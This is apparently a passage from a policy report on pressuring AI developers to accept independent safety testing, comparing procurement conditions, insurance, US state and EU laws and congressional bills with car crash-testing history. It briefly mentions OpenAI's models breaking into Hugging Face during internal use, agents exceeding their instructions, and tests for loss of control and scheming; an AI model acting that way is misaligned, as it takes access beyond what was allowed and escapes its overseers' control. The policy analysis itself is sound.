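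The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare these Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei, which another House committee warned in 2012 was a threat to American networks. Small rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. AI models may be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. According to Bot Mutiny, DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Buyers therefore have good reason to set conditions before a purchase, when they can still easily decline.

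A ban on Chinese companies gives developers no reason to submit to testing. Z.ai would still be banned even if it gave outsiders full access to every model and fixed every fault they found, and the ban would not affect an American developer that refused all outside tests. If the buyer required testing instead, either company could win the contract by submitting to it.

The best argument for a ban is that a test can miss a backdoor, and the committees stress that Chinese developers are increasingly answerable to the Chinese government. That seems reason enough to keep their models out of systems where a single failure would be disastrous. For less sensitive uses, a government could require a test instead, so that developers still have an incentive to submit to one.

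GSA has partly moved away from excluding AI systems by origin. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft of its clause, defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States and banned components made or controlled by non-American entities. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) objected to the ban on behalf of contractors. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose code, training data and weights are all published. This exception does not cover models for which only the weights are published, which include most of the leading Chinese models.

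Bans and test conditions have little financial effect on a developer that gives its models away. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, but according to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If both stopped using Chinese models, the developers would lose users but no sales. The committees report that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so this may change.

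Testers don't need these developers' consent, so a buyer could wait for a government result. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. That is ambitious, given that CAISI took about three weeks to report on GLM-5.2. The Trump administration was considering a different approach in November. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without new restrictions.

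### How much revenue these buyers control

Government buyers account for a much smaller share of AI sales than fleets do of Australian car sales. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department had paid the full amount at once, it would have been only 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue that year, which was about $13 billion, and 0.05% of the roughly $400 billion earned by Google's parent company. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1 per agency. These figures are only a rough guide to late 2026, because both the companies and their government work have grown.

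The government has other business with some developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, launches military satellites, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing to the military. But Meta, the American developer that was slowest to agree to government testing, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. A procurement condition would therefore put little pressure on Meta, and none on developers that sell to no one.

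Private companies could apply much more pressure. Anthropic says business customers brought in about 80% of its revenue in 2025. If banks and hospitals copied a government condition, as Australian companies copied five-star rules, Anthropic could hardly ignore it. But BHP was protecting its own workers, and banks would probably also care most about dangers to themselves, such as hacking and agents that exceed their instructions.

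Even a small share of revenue may be enough if testing costs the developer little. Suppose that buyers with a test condition provide a share *s* of a developer's revenue. The developer launches *k* models a year, each of which adds a fraction *g* to its revenue, and testing delays each launch by *w* weeks. Refusing the tests costs the developer *s* of its yearly revenue, and accepting them costs about *gkw*/52. The two are equal when:

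*w* = 52*s*/(*gk*)

If the developer launches four models a year and each adds 20% to revenue, this becomes *w* = 65*s*.

| Share of revenue behind the condition | Longest delay worth accepting, per launch |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Half a day |
| 1.5% | 1 week |
| 5% | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 13 weeks |

Under these invented numbers, a buyer the size of the Defense Department could probably get OpenAI to accept a test as short as UK AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but might not get a test that delayed each launch by a month. If testers work alongside the developer's own staff and cause no delay, much less buying power would be enough.

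The formula leaves out the legal risk of a bad result and any principled objection to being tested. Anthropic accepted a damaging conflict with the Defense Department over two restrictions on how the department could use Claude. A developer that objected as strongly to outside testing would probably give up a small part of its revenue to avoid it.

### Insurers

Insurers can also press for testing by refusing to cover an untested product or charging more for it. American car insurers fund IIHS's tests, but they don't generally require a good IIHS rating to insure a car. They have relied on publicity and car buyers to put pressure on carmakers.

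Fire insurers did more to make testing a practical requirement. In 1894 the engineer William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago, with insurers' support, to test electrical products for fire risk. It became Underwriters Laboratories, and insurers and building inspectors came to rely on its approval. A maker of electrical goods could refuse to have them tested, but its customers might then have trouble getting a building insured or approved.

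For this to work in AI, insurers have to cover the harm, and many would rather not. In late 2025 several American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. From January 2026 the industry's main supplier of standard policy wording also offered exclusions for generative AI. Insurers are used to losses that happen separately, such as individual car crashes, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also have few past claims to estimate the risk from.

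An insurer that excludes AI risks has no financial reason to ask whether anyone has tested a model. The exclusion could still put some pressure on developers, because a business without cover may ask them for evidence of safety or a promise to pay for any damage. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly. They also recommend that governments require frontier developers bidding for public contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks, in either a specialized or a general policy.

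Some insurers do sell such cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI products that don't work as they should. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup, links insurance to an audit against a standard it helped create. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for that company, so they have a commercial interest in the paper's advice on insurance.

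These insurance products mostly protect businesses against errors and leaks by the AI systems they build or use. A customer who wants cover for a chatbot may have to let an outsider test it, but the outsider is likely to check whether the chatbot gives wrong refunds or reveals private data. The chatbot's maker may have bought the underlying model from OpenAI or Google and be unable to give anyone a version without safeguards.

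Insurance is less suited to catastrophes because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose the limit is $500 million, a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and a test would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The test would save the insurer $500,000 on average, compared with $100 million for society. An insurer might therefore pay for a few runs on an existing cyber range but not for the months of work it takes to build a new one.

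Making cover compulsory for government contractors, as recommended, would at least create demand for these policies. But a company as rich as Google could ask to carry the risk itself, and a developer that had to buy insurance could choose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. The government could prevent this by specifying a minimum level of cover and the depth of the audit. Developers would then be evaluated mainly because of the audit requirement, while the insurer could lose its own money if the auditor missed something.

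## Laws that require disclosure or testing

A developer that dislikes one buyer's conditions can sell to someone else. A law is harder to avoid because it applies to every sale in a territory. Lawmakers can require a company to disclose whether an independent body has tested its product, require it to have the product tested, or forbid sales until the product passes. Car makers have long been subject to versions of all three.

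### Three duties in car law

In 2005 Congress added safety ratings to the price sticker that every new car must carry in its window. On cars built since September 2007, makers have had to print the stars that NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, awarded in its frontal, side and rollover tests. If NHTSA has not rated a car, the maker must print "Not Rated", or "To Be Rated" if the agency has told it in writing that a test is coming. The safety panel must fill at least 8% of the sticker or measure at least 4½ by 3½ inches. A maker that deliberately omits the sticker faces a fine of up to $1,000 per car.

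The sticker law requires makers to label unrated cars "Not Rated", but it does not require anyone to test them. The label stops makers from benefiting when buyers fail to notice that a rating is missing, as the makers of the fattiest salad dressings did before nutrition labels became mandatory. NHTSA tests only some models, so the label does not imply that the maker did anything wrong, but a maker that dislikes it can pay for a test.

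Under a 1966 American law, nobody may sell a new car that fails federal crash standards, but the maker certifies for itself that the car meets them. It can test the car in its own laboratory, or rely on calculations if it takes reasonable care. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If one fails, the agency can order a recall and seek a fine, which in 2025 could reach about $28,000 per car. The maker therefore has to know how its car performs, but no outsider has to test a given model before or after it goes on sale.

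The European Union requires carmakers to get approval before selling a new car model. The maker can apply to the approval authority of any EU country, and a laboratory designated by that authority tests the car or watches the maker test it. A certificate from one country allows the maker to sell the model throughout the EU.

A carmaker can choose which EU country to apply to for approval, and it pays for the tests, so authorities and laboratories have some reason to please it. Volkswagen's diesel cars held valid certificates although their software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. After the scandal broke in 2015, the EU required its members to check cars already on sale. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

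### When car law followed ratings, and when it led

Ratings often came before the matching law, sometimes by decades.

| Crash test | First ratings | Law began to apply |
|---|---|---|
| US, frontal at 35 mph with belted dummies | 1979 | 2007 |
| Europe, frontal | 1997 | 1998 |
| India, frontal | 2014 | 2017 |
| US, side | 1997 | 1993 |

NHTSA's first rating test ran cars into a wall at 35 mph, while the federal standard used 30 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so cars in the rating test had to absorb 36% more of it. NHTSA didn't begin to phase the higher speed into the standard until September 2007. By then carmakers had been designing for it for almost three decades, so most of them probably had to change little.

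The European law came too soon after Euro NCAP's first results to be a response to them. Euro NCAP's crash test was similar to the one in the law, but it was run at 64 km/h instead of 56 km/h, which gave the car 31% more kinetic energy.

In the United States, NHTSA phased in a compulsory side-impact crash test from 1993 and began to rate cars four years later, using the same test run 5 mph faster. A legislature or agency can therefore require a test before anyone publishes ratings, but it helps if engineers already accept the test. AI lawmakers had no such test, because nobody had yet published a rating of AI models based on outside tests for dangerous capabilities. So far they have mostly required companies to publish documents.

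### California and New York: saying who tested

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses outsiders to assess it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

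When a large developer launches a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". This is the closest AI equivalent of the window sticker. A company that used no outside testers can't omit this last item. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

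The company still writes its own account of the testing and puts it on its website, where few customers will look. "Outside experts contributed to our assessment" could describe three weeks of testing with the safeguards off or one afternoon with them on. For cars, by contrast, NHTSA awards the safety stars and prescribes how they appear. California could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring a standard table that lists each tester's name, dates, access level and right to publish.

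SB 53 may already have influenced Meta. The company mentioned no outside testing for Llama 4, but it reported Apollo Research's findings on Muse Spark, which it launched three months after the law took effect. The law did not require Meta to invite Apollo Research, but it did require Meta to describe any outside role, and a company may prefer not to report that there was none. Outside testing at Microsoft and Amazon is largely unknown, but some information should become public under SB 53 if either company releases a model above the law's threshold.

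California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that weakened the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

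New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, thresholds and duties are now similar to those in California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours under RAISE, compared with 15 days in most cases in California, and penalties for violations after the first can reach $3 million. Neither state requires developers to allow outside testing.

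### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois added a duty to hire an outside auditor in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

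The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send the results to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the difference from earlier laws, since California, New York and the EU generally rely on developers' own reports.

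The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. SB 315 requires that framework to cover third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). But OpenAI, for example, has promised outside evaluation only "when available and feasible". If no outsider tested one of its models in a given year, an auditor could accept that testing had not been feasible and report full compliance.

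The audit may even lead developers to promise less, since a company can fail by allowing five weeks of outside testing after committing to six, but can hardly fail if it commits to nothing specific. Publishing the frameworks discourages this by letting journalists and raters compare them, but such comparisons have put little pressure on developers so far. Illinois could fix the problem by requiring every framework to include a minimum, such as one outside test of each major danger before release.

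An audit against a weak framework would still catch some breaches that an outside tester, given only the finished model, would miss. For example, an auditor with access to internal records could find that the company never ran a test it reported, or that its staff used a model for weeks before anyone assessed it.

Other states are working on rules for who may conduct audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors from conducting AI audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. Registration could keep out auditors who sell lenient audits, but it could also exclude good evaluators that are foreign or very small if the state defines "audit" broadly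 and requires a lot of paperwork.

The Transparency Coalition compares these auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputation on each set of books, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But having a great reputation to lose did not stop Andersen from approving the books, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. A developer that can pick its auditor can also replace a strict one, so a registry would do more good if the state also reviewed a sample of the audits.

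### The European Union's Act and Code

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The Act leaves open whether company staff or outsiders do the testing.

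The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, applies to companies that choose to sign it. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test for four risks, in addition to the company's own tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyze their test runs without permission. For most risks, the Code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation. By comparison, UK AISI's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took four days.

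A signatory can skip outside testing in two situations. The first is when its model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. This spares developers from repeating weeks of work after every small update. However, the exemption relies heavily on the developer's own comparison of the two models, which can differ in capability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved.

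The second exception applies when the developer has looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The developer can still launch, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a reluctant developer might use it to avoid evaluation, since it can easily deter applicants by offering poor terms. The Commission could close this loophole by keeping a list of evaluators and asking those that declined why they did.

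More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate, and the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information. But Meta never promised to use outside evaluators, and the Act does not clearly require them.

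Whether a developer signed the EU's code of practice is a poor guide to whether its models get outside testing. Meta did not sign, but the following year it brought in Apollo Research and Irregular to test Muse Spark. Amazon and Mistral did sign, and there is no clear public record of outside testing for either. The European Commission may know more, because signatories send it a safety report on each model.

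xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright. For outside testing its partial signature counts as a full one, because the duty to use independent evaluators is in the chapter it signed. It has to prove by other means that it follows the Act on transparency and copyright. xAI has since stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, but it can't ignore the Commission as cheaply.

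On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations it can demand access to the model through an interface or to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for general-purpose AI can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

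It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use these powers. It opened a case against the social network X under another EU digital law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, two years later. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | What must be tested | Who chooses the tester | Maximum penalty |
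|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the company's own methods | Developer, if it uses one | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE (New York) | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Developer, if it uses one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nearly the same | The same, plus a yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
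| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Systemic risks, by state-of-the-art methods | Developer; the Commission in an investigation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | Four named dangers, by outsiders unless an exception applies | Developer | None of its own |

None of these laws requires a developer to pass an independent test before releasing a model. The EU comes closest because the Commission can choose its own tester and withdraw a model, but it would normally act after the release.

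The American fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so a $1 million fine would equal roughly 40 minutes of it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the same fine would equal little more than a minute of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $12 billion for Alphabet.

If a new model adds 20% to OpenAI's yearly revenue, the invented figure used earlier, each week of delay costs the company about $50 million. A company that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine than delay a launch by half a day. Developers probably comply with the state laws for reasons other than the fine: a violation would make embarrassing news, could count against them in a lawsuit, and might persuade legislators to pass a harsher law. Those reasons are weaker for a company that already doesn't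 mind bad publicity.

### The contest in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed heavier duties than any state has adopted. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the department would test them for dangers such as loss of control and scheming, with some tests classified. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

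In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a different tester, the National Security Agency. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts President Trump's voluntary framework with Warner's Secure AI Act, which would require developers to give the agency access at least 21 days before release. The agency would get the model's weights, and a developer that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That minimum is about 0.3% of what OpenAI earned per day in 2025, compared with nearly 3% for Hawley's minimum.

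The bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This ability-based definition can cover a well-designed model that stays under a computing threshold. For example, DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens (words or parts of words) for its 2024 V3 model. A common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token puts its training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold. But the definition is somewhat circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using a computing threshold to trigger a short screening test.

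Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June and introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The July bill's full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". The June draft defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by a model's anticipated benefits. A developer could argue about that definition for years, whereas a car crash standard limits the forces on a test dummy.

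By September, the summer's incidents had made legislation more urgent. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked for compulsory independent audits. But by the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

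On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a simpler bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

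Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's request for unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, left no role for "independent judges", and did nothing about the growing number of state laws. He was working on a separate federal bill on catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

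Cruz's first point deserves an answer because the Commerce Department had recently restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, and a board inside it could favor or punish companies for political reasons. A right to a quick court appeal would remove much of that risk without weakening the test. Senators had already complained about improvised controls on models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office in August, argued that a rigorous and predictable evaluation process requires a statute. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to start again in the next one.

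### What Anthropic's chief executive proposed

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require more than disclosure. In June 2026 the company published a framework that would require developers to test their most capable models and use outside evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The government could delay or block a release that posed catastrophic risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists these risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

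The spending test matters because a company can build a frontier model before it has many customers. Under the American state laws, such a company would be exempt from the main duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

In November Amodei proposed further requirements in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

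These proposals would check models earlier than the June framework did. A power to block releases can't prevent harm that a model causes while only its developer is using it, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A waiting period before internal use would give outsiders time to test such a model. But it would be much harder to enforce than a block on releases, because the government can see a launch but not what a company's own researchers run on its servers. This is presumably why Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies.

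### Whether a mandate would backfire

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The American thresholds largely address one version of this worry, that compulsory testing would be too expensive for small competitors. If an audit cost $2 million, a company just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it, while companies below the threshold would be exempt. The EU's computing threshold could apply to a smaller company, though small signatories to the Code are promised help from the Commission.

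A better-supported objection is that companies subject to a law will help write it and weaken it. New York cut its fine for a first violation by 90%, and Illinois lets developers write their own frameworks and hire the auditors who check them. OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This influence is a reason to take the choice of tester away from developers. It is not a good argument against mandates, because developers have even more influence over promises they make voluntarily. Anthropic has a commercial interest in compulsory testing because it already accepts more testing than some rivals, but its June proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's own models.

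Some industry groups think audits would expose trade secrets and private records. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, raised both concerns in a statement carried by ArcaMax, objecting to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal bill that would also establish CAISI in law. Congress could address these concerns with confidentiality rules, which it would need anyway if it gave an agency a model's weights.

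A mandate may also require more testing than evaluators can deliver, so much depends on what happens when they miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could launch if it missed its deadline. Such a rule would bind developers only when CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. If developers had to wait for the evaluation instead, an understaffed or hostile agency could hold them up indefinitely. Congress faced a similar choice over slow drug approvals in 1992 and let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for target dates. The institute thinks that, with about five frontier companies to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than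 a new private industry of assessors.

Writing a test into law risks locking in a weak one, as has happened with cars. The US federal standard for the strength of car seats dates from 1967 and has barely changed. US rules also kept adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle another driver, off the road until 2022, years after Europe allowed them. AI tests become outdated much faster. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that models could hardly write a coherent line of code four years earlier and now produce most of the software at the leading AI companies. A law passed in early 2026 that required models to attempt The Last Ones would have named a test that several models could solve by the summer.

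Lawmakers can avoid this by naming the danger and leaving the test to a body that can revise it, as the EU does when it asks for state-of-the-art methods. But such vague wording helps a developer that wants an easy test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts do not agree on the key risks. A public agency that published its chosen tests each year, and kept some of the tasks secret, would leave developers less room to choose an easy test than a general phrase in a statute does.

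The last objection is that state and federal rules will conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill, although Microsoft and Meta, among others, had made the pause a priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Cruz calls those laws a "burgeoning patchwork". The complaint is still premature for frontier developers because the three state laws are so alike, but it would be stronger if California refused to register an auditor that Illinois accepted.

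Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, while Cruz and the administration prefer one national standard. Car law offers a compromise, in which a federal safety standard overrides a state's only if both cover the same aspect of a car's performance and the federal one is in effect. Under a similar rule for AI, a federal law requiring testing before release would replace state rules on such testing, but Illinois's audit requirement would stand until Congress wrote its own audit rules.

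## Developers these levers do not easily reach

A government has little legal power over a company that does no business in its territory, and most of the testing rules in force or before Congress apply when a developer releases or sells a model. These limits make it hard to pressure developers that are based abroad, give their models away, or keep their strongest models for their own staff.

Developers of the first two kinds are largely the same companies. Of the 12 developers whose testing record this report described earlier, five are based outside the United States: Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. All five publish the weights of leading models, and none of the seven American companies is known mainly for doing so. Chan describes open models as overwhelmingly Chinese in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*.

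Whether these five count as frontier developers depends on the definition. Brundage and colleagues include any system within a year of the state of the art, which covers the leading Chinese models. A three-month cutoff would exclude them all, at least in cyber ability, where UK AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. Nobody outside the companies can count the models that developers use only internally. Every developer probably has some, if only for the weeks before a launch.

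### Chinese carmakers in Europe

The Landwind, an SUV made by China's Jiangling, went on sale in the Netherlands in 2005 for about €17,000, over 40% less than comparable cars. China Car History's *Crashed Export Dreams* (2021) recounts that its Dutch importer, Peter Bijvelds, had obtained approval for it in Germany. Several motoring clubs, including Germany's ADAC, then ran their own crash test at 64 km/h. Mail & Guardian's *Chinese SUV's 'catastrophic' crash-test results* (2005) reports that the frame collapsed and engineers had to cut off part of the dummy's legs to free it. ADAC had never recorded a worse result in a frontal crash test.

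Bijvelds had a German inspection agency crash the car again, with an added support beam and at a lower speed. He then announced that the Landwind was "fully compliant with current EU regulations" (China Daily, *Chinese car passes crash test in Germany*, 2005). His result and the clubs' could both be correct, since the legal test was easier. The clubs had published their result during the Frankfurt motor show, where Landwind had a stand, so the company had some reason to suspect that the clubs wanted to embarrass it.

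Jiangling could give up on expanding in Europe because it sold far more Landwinds in China. It sold about 150 a week there in 2005, compared with a total of 132 in the Netherlands between 2005 and 2009. It shelved its plans for the rest of Europe, and its Chinese sales rose the next year.

Brilliance, the next Chinese company to try, did not give up so quickly. Its BS6 sedan got one star in a 2007 ADAC test that followed Euro NCAP's rules. DW's *Chinese Car Crumples* (2007) reported that only 350 of the cars were on the road in Germany and the Benelux countries, but the importer promised to improve the car and send ADAC a new prototype within weeks.

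| Year | Car | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Landwind | ADAC and other clubs | ADAC's worst frontal result |
| 2007 | Brilliance BS6 | ADAC | 1 star |
| 2010 | Landwind CV9 | Euro NCAP | 2 stars |
| 2013 | Qoros 3 | Euro NCAP | 5 stars |
| 2026 | AION UT, Geely E2, Leapmotor B05 | Euro NCAP | 5 stars each |

The Landwind CV9 was the first Chinese-made car that Euro NCAP tested. It came close to three stars for protecting adults but had no side airbags or electronic stability control (Euro NCAP, 2010). Three years later, the Qoros 3 did better than the other 32 cars tested that year (Euro NCAP, 2014).

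The Qoros result did not open the European market to Chinese makers, who still had only 0.3% of it in 2020. Inovev's *Chinese carmakers held 8% of the European market* (2026), which reports that figure, attributes much of their later growth to low prices. Their share reached 6% in 2025 and, according to Ge's *Chinese Carmakers Grow European Market Share to 13% in June* (2026), 13% in June 2026. As the European market became more valuable to them, they had more of their cars tested. Euro NCAP (2026) says the number of Chinese cars it assesses has risen nearly tenfold since 2021. The three Chinese cars that earned five stars in September did so under that year's tougher rules, while the Spanish Cupra Raval needed an optional safety pack to get the same rating.

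European law does not require a Euro NCAP rating, but Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026) says that ratings are "increasingly regarded as essential to compete" in Europe. Euro NCAP has an interest in saying so, but it also reports a specific case. When a seat latch on the MG 3 failed in a test, MG, which China's SAIC owns, redesigned the part and took action on cars it had already sold.

Besides access to Europe, the causes included China's own crash-rating program, which dates from 2006, and Geely's purchase of Volvo in 2010. But the European tests gave Chinese carmakers a standard they could meet, and those that met it could sell their cars. Chinese AI developers have no equivalent in the United States. Just before a November summit in Wuzhen, the US government told its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the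 Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). DeepSeek cannot reverse that order by passing a test.

### What Chinese developers submit to at home

Chinese law already makes developers assess a model before they offer it to the public, which no American state does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

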